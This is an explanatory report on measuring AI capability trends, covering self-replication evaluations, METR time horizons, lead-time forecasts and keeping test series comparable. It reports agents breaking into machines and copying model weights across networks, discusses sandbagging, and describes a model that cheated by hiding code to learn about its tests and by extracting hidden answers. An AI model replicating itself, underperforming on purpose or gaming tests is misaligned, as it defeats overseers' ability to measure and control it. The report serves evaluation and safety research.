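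This pattern is one of the best reasons to track the parts. As the success rate on each step rises from 50% to 80%, the success rate on the whole task rises from almost zero to about 11%. Another 15 points on each step raise it to 60%. Evaluators who measured only the whole task would see little change for a long time and then a very rapid rise, while those who measured the parts would see improvement throughout.

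Real steps are rarely independent, however. Air and colleagues' results show what a correct calculation requires. One model from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, gained control of the target machine in 64% of the runs in which it did not refuse. It reached the point of finding the model files in 26% of runs, and produced a working copy in 19%. So it found the files in about 41% of the runs that had got as far as taking control, and finished 73% of the runs that had found the files:

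$$0.64\times0.41\times0.73\approx0.19$$

This multiplication works because each rate covers only runs that completed the previous stage. RepliBench measures its tasks separately, each from a starting point that evaluators prepared. To multiply those scores, we would have to assume that an agent reaching a step after hours of its own work does as well as one starting fresh.

A model may do much worse on the whole task than its results on the separate parts suggest. An early mistake can leave a machine in a state that causes trouble later, and a long task can fill the model's context window. In the Qwen runs, the biggest loss came when the main agent handed the copying to a second agent. Separate tests of breaking in and copying could easily have missed that problem, since neither would have included the handover.

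An agent can also do much better than the product of its success rates on each step. Suppose an agent completes all ten steps on the half of target machines that have a standard setup, and fails every step on the other half. Each step tested separately has a 50% success rate, but the agent completes the whole process 50% of the time, rather than the roughly 0.1% that multiplication gives. Retries also help. If an agent with an 80% chance of success at each step can notice a failure and try once more with the same odds, its chance at each step rises to 96%, and its chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 66%.

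The ability to recover from mistakes matters a great deal in self-replication, but a test of a single short step may hardly measure it. Two models with similar scores on individual steps could therefore differ greatly on the full task. Tests of individual steps can give the earlier signal, but evaluators need to test the full task occasionally to find out how step scores relate to performance on it.

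### The dispute over the "red line"

Four months before RepliBench, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that agents built on two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, had copied themselves. Both models were smaller and weaker than the leading ones of the time. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, gives the success rates as 50% for the Llama agent and 90% for the Qwen agent.

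A March 2025 follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reports in its abstract that 11 of 32 systems succeeded. The Fudan researchers say they followed the same evaluation protocol as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had rated their own models as minimal risk for self-replication.

In 2025, AISI found that much stronger models had trouble copying themselves onto new machines, although the Fudan group had reported that weaker models succeeded in most attempts. The results probably differ because the groups set tasks of very different difficulty. Air and colleagues point out that agents in the follow-up already had access to the machine they were to copy themselves onto. RepliBench, by contrast, includes copying across a network of machines, where the copy must then repeat the process.

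The LessWrong critique accepts that the original agents copied their weights and scaffold and adapted when something went wrong. But it notes that they did not meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication, which also requires earning money and acquiring computing power.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the Fudan follow-up as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. The review points out that neither study had models sustain replication through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection.

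Much of the dispute comes from treating replication as a line that a model has either crossed or not. The Fudan result is important for judging whether a model can install a running copy of itself when nothing stands in its way, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model could survive on the internet against people trying to stop it. Both can reasonably be called self-replication, and a pass-or-fail result does not show which one the researchers tested.

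An easy test is also a poor basis for a long series of measurements, because if one model already passes 90% of the time, its successors have almost no room to score higher. The follow-up was more informative in this respect because it tested 32 systems of varying strength and found that the more capable ones replicated more successfully. Harder versions of the same task could have extended that comparison to later models.

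### Tests of the whole process in 2026

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade published a test that came closer to covering the whole process of self-replication. An agent had to break into another computer, copy a model and its scaffold there, and get the copy running without human help. The targets were deliberately easy, each with one simple weakness and no defences. The group ran the same test on three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI.

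| Model | Released | Refused | Working copy, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 runs | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 runs | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 runs | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 runs | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 runs | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 runs | 33% |

The jump from 16% to 81% took three months. With fewer than 40 counted runs for each model, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Air and colleagues divide the process into eight milestones. If all eight were equally hard and independent, the success rate on each would be about 70% for Opus 4, 80% for Opus 4.5 and 97% for Opus 4.6. The jump is so sudden partly because the overall success rate is the product of these eight rates, but cutting the failure rate per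 milestone from 20% to 3% is a large improvement in itself.

Results from OpenAI's models show more clearly what a test of the whole process can miss. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both scored zero, although they usually broke into the target. The final scores alone would have shown no progress between the two, and then a third of runs succeeding four months later. The separate milestone results showed that the models could already do much of the process.

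Scores also depend on how evaluators count refusals. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so counting refusals as failures would reduce its score from 33% to 15%. Excluding them is sensible for measuring capability, as long as evaluators do it for every model.

The Claude and GPT agents installed a Qwen model rather than copies of themselves, because their developers keep the weights private. Smaller Qwen models copied their own weights, and the best succeeded in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, that model spread to three more machines, with each new copy attacking the next target.

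Cybersecurity experts still doubted that this posed an immediate threat, mainly because of the models' size, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention, and the most powerful models need more computing resources than an intruder could easily find.

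That objection applies less to small models, which other researchers examined later in the year. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes an academic prototype of a computer virus that runs an AI model on the machines it infects and uses the model to find more machines. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of whether openly available models could spread across cheap household devices.

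Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. A larger model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed a simplified version of the process. It reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

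The tests also produced a clear case of steps that are not independent. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Applying the first generation's success rate to every copy would have badly underestimated later generations' success.

Zhou and Freeman estimated from the rate at which small models had been improving that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The 2023 pilot was meant to make this sort of forecast possible, and this one is specific enough to be proved wrong. But it predicts success only in Anthropic's simplified test, which is a much weaker claim than that small models will spread across real homes.

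Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the software project Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic had set up the experiment to succeed. The researchers launched the agents with their own software and explicitly instructed them to spread, and the target machines required no login. The instructions are not a serious flaw in a test of capability, but the missing login matters more. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success because no login was required. The model directing the copying also ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it. Shutting down that server would have stopped the spread, so the experiment did not produce the self-sufficient replicator that Zhou and Freeman warn about.

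None of these results can be added to AISI's series, because each group used its own tasks, targets and definition of success. A single group can also change its test between rounds. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, added a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down the agent's services. Palisade's six results form the most recent public series that applies one replication test to successive leading models, and the last model tested is from March 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then, and both had already reduced the role of self-replication in their safety frameworks.

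## What a series of results shows that one late test cannot

In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Evaluators can tell from that figure alone roughly how capable the model was, but not how soon a much more capable model might follow. If they also have results for earlier models, they can estimate how fast time horizons have been rising and how far individual models tend to fall from the trend. They can then work out how long they probably have before models reach a threshold, and how far off that estimate might be.

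Nguyen and Fithian mention Steinhardt's 2026 comparison of METR's graph to the Keeling Curve, the long record that showed how quickly atmospheric carbon dioxide was rising. One reading, however accurate, could not have shown that. But instruments measure carbon dioxide directly, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that can change when the method improves.

### From a slope to a lead time

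If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the lead time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go:

$$\text{lead time}=\text{doubling time}\times\log_2\left(\frac{\text{threshold}}{\text{current level}}\right)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer decides it will need stronger safeguards once a model has a 160-hour horizon, about a working month. That is 5.05 doublings from Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The developer has about 35 months at the seven-month doubling time from METR's 2025 paper, 22 months at the 4.3 months METR estimated in January 2026, and 18 months at the November estimate of 3.6 months. Models could therefore reach the threshold anywhere from May 2027 to late 2028, and no test of Opus 4.5 alone could narrow that range.

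The level is uncertain too. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5.

| Doubling time | Lead time from 1 h 50 min | Lead time from 4 h 49 min | Lead time from 21 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 45 months | 35 months | 21 months |
| 4.3 months | 28 months | 22 months | 13 months |
| 3.6 months | 23 months | 18 months | 11 months |

A series also helps with this, because evaluators can start from the fitted line, which uses every model's results, instead of from the latest model's noisy result.

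An error in the level shifts the forecast by the same number of months however distant the threshold is, but an error in the slope shifts it more for more distant thresholds. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is therefore reassuring about lead times. METR treats each task's human time estimate as exact. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in those estimates, the intervals around individual horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%, which is about two months of the 22 in the example.

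The reanalysis considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, an error of that size would shift the estimated date of reaching a threshold by about five months, whether the threshold was 160 hours or 1,600.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a similar point about a bigger error. It argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR does not model how difficulty varies among tasks of the same length, and hard tasks lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it. Even so, the correction moves forecasts by no more than about a year, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at the fastest of METR's three rates.

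The gap between benchmark horizons and real work may be larger than that. Naam estimated a 33-fold gap for OpenAI. If the developer's threshold refers to real research, and real work improves as fast as the benchmark, a gap of that size adds another five doublings and extends the lead time from 22 months to 44. So a developer can estimate the slope very well and still be wrong by nearly two years about when to act.

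Some errors change both the level and the slope of a trend. METR (2026) reports that it had made a mistake with regularization, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Fixing it shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, but because recent models' horizons shrank more, the trend also became slightly less steep.

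The doubling time and the threshold must also use the same measure of time horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a horizon as the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. By that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The 160-hour threshold was set for the 50% horizon, so using it in the formula with the 1.9-month doubling time gives a meaningless lead time of under ten months. Evaluators need to choose one measure and state the threshold in it before they see the results.

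### Why the earliest results count most

How well evaluators know the slope depends heavily on how long a period their results cover. The standard error of a fitted slope is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2}}$$

where σ is the scatter around the line, *x* is each model's release date, and *x̄* is the average date. The further the dates lie from their average, the smaller the error.

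Suppose a company releases five models at even intervals over two years. If it instead releases them at even intervals over six months, each release date is a quarter as far from the average date, so the standard error of the trend's slope is four times as large.

This calculation assumes a scatter of 0.6 doublings, which means that a typical model's horizon is above or below the trend by a factor of about 1.5. It also assumes a true slope of 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. For the two-year series, two standard errors are 0.8 doublings a year, so evaluators would have about a 95% chance of finding a slope between 2.0 and 3.6. In the 160-hour example, this range gives a lead time between 17 and 30 months.

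For the six-month series, two standard errors are 3.0 doublings a year, which is more than the slope, so the evaluators could not exclude zero growth or a lead time as short as ten months. The ranges for both series are too narrow, because evaluators would have to estimate the scatter from the same five models. The usual correction makes each range about 60% wider, though the two-year range still excludes zero growth.

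Testing more models does little to make up for a short period. To match the precision of the two-year series, evaluators would need about 118 models spread evenly over the six months. Adding one comparable result from 18 months before the first of their five recent models helps far more, reducing two standard errors from 3.0 doublings a year to 0.7.

This gives evaluators a practical reason to test even a model that obviously poses no danger. The result may be of little use at the time but become one of the most useful in the series two years later.

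It also means a mistake in an early result does more damage. If evaluators underestimate the first model in the two-year series by one doubling, the slope comes out 0.4 doublings a year too steep. The same mistake with the middle model would not change the slope.

GPT-4's horizon is one of the results with the most influence on the slope of the trend that METR fits from 2023 onward, because GPT-4 is one of the oldest models in it. It is also one of the harder results to measure precisely. Nguyen and Fithian give it as four minutes, which is in the flat stretch they found between two and 30 minutes, where a small difference in ability can change a model's horizon a lot.

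### Spotting a result that is too low

A series can also give evaluators a reason to distrust a low score. Suppose the two-year series predicts that the next model, due six months after the last, will have a four-hour horizon. Allowing for the scatter and the uncertainty in the line, about 95% of results should be within a factor of 3.3 of that, so a horizon below about 1 hour 12 minutes would be surprising. With the six-month series, only a horizon below about 39 minutes would be surprising. Evaluators who run only one test have no trend to compare the result with and might accept it.

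A surprisingly low score may be correct, because some models are built to be small and cheap. But the score may also be too low because the scaffold suits the model badly, or because the evaluators set too tight a limit on how much text the model could process. The most worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could, perhaps because it has worked out that a high score would lead to restrictions.

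Evaluators cannot tell from the score alone which explanation is right, but it gives them a reason to investigate further. They can try another scaffold, raise the limits or read the model's reasoning. For its GPT-5 evaluation, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and also found many cases of cheating. METR then asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers increased its confidence that the results were not misleading. Evaluators can do this without a series, but such checks take time and need the developer's cooperation, so it helps to know which models need them most.

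A trend reveals underperformance only when a model falls further short of its abilities than its predecessors did. If every model in a series underperforms by the same factor, the line is too low but still straight, and no result stands out. If elicitation draws out a smaller share of each new generation's ability, the slope is too shallow and the lead time looks longer than it is. A model that knew METR's published trend could also aim for a score close to it.

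Some low results come from the statistical method. METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of a model's success rates separately. A model that improves at tasks it rarely completes can therefore get a shorter 80% horizon without getting worse at easier tasks. Evaluators who saw only the 80% figure might wrongly suspect a problem.

### Whether evaluators could test old models later

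A late start does not necessarily prevent evaluators from measuring a trend, because the slope formula uses the dates when developers released their models, not the dates when evaluators tested them. If the old models still exist and can run the same tasks, evaluators could assemble in a month a series as precise as one that took five years. METR did much of this when it extended its first graph back from 2024 to GPT-2.

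How much evaluators can recover depends on whether the model is open. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, but when a developer withdraws a closed one, outsiders have to leave a gap in the series or use a substitute, as AISI did for some models from before 2025.

Versions that a company never released are even harder to get. These include models partway through training, which the 2023 pilot team wanted to test, and models without refusal training, which are particularly useful for measuring capability because a refusal can look like inability. Only the developer could supply either kind years later, and only if it had kept them.

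Sometimes the old models are available but testing them again isn't worth the effort. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, it did not re-estimate any models from before 2023, so it cannot directly compare growth rates on the two suites over the whole period (METR, 2026). An evaluator starting with no earlier results may well not go back to old models either.

Evaluators who start late also have trouble finding tasks that are not in the models' training data. Once a task and its solution are on the internet, they may end up in the training data of later models, but not of models whose training had already ended. A late evaluator who uses well-known public tasks may therefore overestimate the recent models but not the old ones, which makes progress look faster than it was. New tasks avoid this, but the evaluator has to write and time them first. METR keeps some tasks private, and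 when it tests an openly available model, it uses only hosting services that do not retain the data.

Even when it already has the models and tasks, METR needs at least one or two weeks per evaluation. Testing five old models one after another would take five to ten weeks. That delay is a serious problem if the model that prompted the concern is due for release next month, though it hardly matters when a threshold is two years away. METR does not keep up with every release, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time-horizon estimate.

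A series assembled in hindsight also has no record of predicting anything. Its makers know how the models turned out when they choose the tasks, and may unintentionally favour tasks that show a smooth trend. If evaluators publish each result as they get it, other people can make forecasts from the series and check them against later results.

Most of these losses are avoidable without a full programme of early testing. Developers could keep copies of old models, including versions they never released, and evaluators could write tasks and keep them private until they were needed. Running those tasks on the old models later would recover most of the slope, but it would not give anyone an estimate of lead time in the meantime, or show whether such estimates could be trusted.

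### How forecasts from trends have done

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because growth might recently have sped up. Going from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours by December means doubling about every 5.6 months, roughly midway between the seven-month trend and the 4.3 months METR published two weeks later.

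In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, but the results on individual tasks were hard to dismiss. Of the suite's 19 software tasks rated at more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time. In a second post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

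By METR's November update, the best agents had a horizon of about a working week. If that is 40 hours, the January forecast was about 0.7 doublings too low. The revised guess was at least 1.3 doublings too high, although a longer result could still appear before the end of December. METR had also changed its tasks in the meantime, so neither comparison is exact. Still, the revision made after one striking model seems to have been too large.

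Simple extrapolation did better than either forecast. Twelve months of growth from Opus 4.5's horizon gives 16 hours at a doubling time of seven months, 33 hours at 4.3 months and 49 hours at 3.6 months. The 33-hour figure is the fairest test, because METR published the 4.3-month estimate in January, before the 2026 models came out. That figure was within 0.3 doublings of 40 hours, which is less than the typical scatter assumed in the earlier example. The 3.6-month estimate was no more accurate, even though METR made it after the 2026 results were available.

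*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Most people on the LEAP forecasting panel expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. A company that had timed its safeguards to the panel's forecast would have been eight months late. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, with a range of about five to nine, and in October considered that forecast on track.

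Todd did much worse on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, predicting that models would score 32% by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Todd gives two reasons for such errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd put many forecasts halfway between the slow trend and the fast one, and the fast one continued. Todd also hadn't appreciated that at low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

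The midpoint between two trends is a poor deadline, even though it limits the size of a possible error, because being late is usually much worse than being early. In the 160-hour example, the seven-month trend gives 35 months and the 4.3-month trend gives 22. A developer that planned for the midpoint would have its safeguards ready about seven months late if the faster trend continued, or about seven months early if the slower one returned.

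Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Cotra's predictions for 2025 were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the people behind the scenario, found that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed a year away would take about 18 months. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75%.

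In November, one new estimate of the rate of progress led the forecasters behind that scenario to bring their expected date more than a year closer. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) then forecast that AI systems able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Until then, even the most bullish of the forecasters had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

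METR's most recent extrapolation will be easy to check. Kinniment and colleagues calculate that models will reach a 200-hour horizon in July 2027 if the trend continues. The formula gives the same date, since going from 40 hours to 200 takes 2.3 doublings, which at 3.6 months each is a little over eight months from November 2026. METR's interval for the doubling time, 2.1 to 4.9 months, gives a range from about April to early November 2027.

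The record is short, and most of it comes from a period of unusually fast growth. It supports extrapolating a horizon about a year ahead on tasks like METR's. Nobody has yet tested a forecast five doublings ahead, as in the 160-hour example. The 2025 paper's seven-month doubling trend would have failed such a test if progress had continued at the recent rate.

### What a sudden jump would do

The lead-time formula assumes that the next few years will resemble the last few. If one new model improved on its predecessor by 2.8 doublings, a normal year's progress on the trend, the lead time of the developer in the example would fall from 22 months to about ten on the day it tested the model. If the improvement were five doublings, the developer would have almost no warning.

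Evaluators can use a series to see how large past jumps have been and plan for another of the same size. Opus 4.6's horizon was 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5's, but the trend predicted only about 0.6 for the two and a half months between them. The extra 0.7 doublings shortened the lead time by about three months. A developer that needs a year to prepare should therefore start while its estimated lead time is still at least 15 months. This is only a rule of thumb, because a future jump could be larger than any before it and wide uncertainty intervals make past jumps hard to measure.

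FrontierMath had a much larger jump. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, compared with a previous best of about 2%. Cotra had forecast future scores about a week earlier, with no trend to work from because the benchmark was less than two months old. A longer record might have shown how unusual the jump was, but Cotra probably could not have used it to predict the jump.

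Pass-or-fail scoring, as in tests of the whole replication process, can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

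FrontierMath scores had provided more warning, rising from 24% to 40% during 2025. Todd, who had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at only 7%, had not expected the scores to rise so fast and had also thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights. A series of scores can therefore show an ability developing before it produces a dramatic result, but forecasters still have to judge how fast the scores will rise and whether they measure the right thing.

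Progress could also speed up gradually. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 4.3 months, the lead time in the example would be about 18 months instead of 22. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the existing results are too sparse to identify the shape of the curve. METR found that a steady exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, in which each doubling is faster than the last. That rules out strong acceleration in the years the data covers, but not acceleration that began later.

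Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a plausible reason to expect progress to accelerate. If AI speeds up the researchers who build the next AI, the effect could compound, and Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. But Cotra also says that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. By Cotra's very uncertain estimate, Anthropic's researchers may already need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI to keep overall progress at twice its old rate. Whether progress continues to accelerate depends on which effect is stronger, and a series of past results cannot show that in advance.

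A series of results would be much less useful if capabilities jumped or accelerated rapidly. A careful test just before release can detect a model that has passed a threshold however it got there, but a developer relying on the trend might not have scheduled one. Important models are therefore still worth testing before release, even when the trend suggests the threshold is years away.

It also makes a slow trend less reassuring. In the post that revised the 24-hour forecast, Cotra put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at only about 10%, but could no longer find a solid trend to extrapolate that would rule it out.

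## Keeping results comparable as models and tests change

Forecasts from a trend assume that all its points measure the same thing. In 2026, METR changed its task suite twice, replaced the software that runs its tests and corrected an error in its analysis. Models also became too strong for many of the tasks, and one cheated so often that METR could not settle on a time horizon for it. At the 4.3-month doubling time METR estimated in January, these problems shifted some results by the equivalent of about one month of progress and others by as much as 20 months.

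### Saturation

When models saturate an ordinary benchmark, their scores bunch together near the top. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test on which leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and the remaining differences between models could be noise.

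A time horizon has no maximum, so its estimate becomes less precise when a model solves most of the test suite. METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails to measure its horizon precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could set an upper limit on its ability. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to roughly eight or 20 hours.

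Suppose, for example, that a suite has ten 16-hour tasks and nothing longer, and that models' log-odds of success fall by 0.6 per doubling of task length, as in the earlier example. A model with a 32-hour horizon would succeed on about 65% of the 16-hour tasks, and one with a 64-hour horizon on about 77%. With only ten tasks, luck typically moves a success rate by about 14 percentage points, so evaluators could not tell the two models apart. Running each task more often would help only a little, because agents usually get the same result on repeated attempts.

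METR's larger suite of January 2026 eased the problem for a while. It had 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, up from 14, and the top of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The hardest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, but there are too few of them to measure horizons that long.

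A saturated result is still useful as a lower limit. Opus 4.6's interval would be good evidence that the model had passed a developer's threshold of a five-hour horizon, but it would not show whether the model had passed a 40-hour threshold.

### New tasks in an old series

After evaluators replace a saturated suite, the new results may not match the old ones. In January, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15, and revised the definition or human time estimate of 53 others. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new suite were unchanged.

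To join the two suites, METR fitted a hybrid trend, using old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and new results for later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as with the old results alone. This match offers limited reassurance, because the three oldest models strongly influence the slope and their results are identical in both versions. For models since 2023, where METR had results from both suites, the doubling time was about a fifth shorter with the new results than with the old ones.

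The change in individual models' horizons explains the difference.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
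| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was four doublings longer than the later GPT-4's on the old suite and almost six doublings longer on the new one, although neither model had changed. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found probably explains part of the difference, because it makes GPT-4's horizon hard to measure precisely.

METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better but accepts that the suite measures a slightly different quantity. The new doubling time was within the old one's confidence interval, but METR points out that this is a weak check. The interval allows for a completely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites shared most of their tasks, so their results should have agreed more closely.

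The November 2026 suite is harder to link to its predecessor. According to Newsroom America, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. A model can link two suites only if both measure it well. The older suite is unreliable for horizons above 16 hours, and models with much shorter horizons will fail nearly all of the new long tasks, so only a narrow range of models can link the two suites at the top of the scale.

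The last part of the trend, from 16 hours to about a working week, therefore depends on the new tasks alone. If those tasks are easier for AI than their length suggests, the newest horizons are overestimates, and no one can detect the error from the older results.

### Corrections to the analysis

A horizon can also change when the models, tasks and results stay the same. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 hours when it corrected a regularization mistake on 3 March.

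The correction also reduced the model's measured gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.5, from 1.4 doublings to 1.3. METR's estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes in January and 293 minutes by August.

METR's two-parameter curve also makes long horizons depend on results from short tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, reports that if the data is edited so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on all the short tasks it failed, its horizon falls by about 25%, even though its results have improved. The failures on short tasks had made the curve flatter, and without them it drops more steeply and reaches 50% success sooner.

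An evaluator that has kept the result of every run can correct a mistake in its analysis by redoing the calculation for all its models, without testing any of them again.

### Models that cheat

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its basic scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

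The model's horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, and the top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting them as failures can underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding holes in the test. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a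 robust measurement.

The rule for scoring cheating would have mattered little for older models that rarely cheated. If cheating becomes more common with each generation and evaluators keep counting it as failure, the trend will understate the growth in what models can do. METR believes that cheating rates also depend partly on the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks, so an evaluator could change a model's measured horizon just by rewriting the instructions.

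METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. That was a sensible use of the trend, but evaluators who use a trend to decide which interpretation of a result is believable can't then count that result as independent evidence for the trend.

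### Better scaffolds

UK AISI measured how much a model's scaffold, the software around it, affects its success on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems. It compared the strongest model at each date in a very simple scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold that outside developers had built by then. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%.

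The newest models in the simple scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. If evaluators had switched from the simple scaffold to the best one partway through a series, the resulting gain could have looked like more than a generation of model progress.

The two lines later moved closer together. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had started to matter less, SWE-bench was saturating, or developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models. Whatever the cause, the line for the simple scaffold must have risen faster. Two careful evaluators using different scaffolds could therefore report different rates of progress for the same models on the same problems.

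Smaller software changes can affect results too. In January, METR moved its tests from its own system, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell from 9.2 minutes under Vivaria to 6.0 under Inspect, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only the score differences for GPT-4o and o3 were statistically significant. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold and prompts happened to suit those two models.

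### Ways to keep a series comparable

METR could separate the effect of January's new software from that of the new tasks because it had compared the old and new software on the same tasks. It ran five models on the old tasks under both systems, then three models on the new tasks under both. On the new tasks the differences were very small, with o3 at 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect.

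A new suite should keep a good number of old tasks unchanged, so that evaluators can check whether a model's score on them has changed. Evaluators can retire the easiest tasks once every current model passes them, as long as each new suite overlaps with the one before. But if a task has a bug that lets models cheat, evaluators have to fix it and retest some old models on it.

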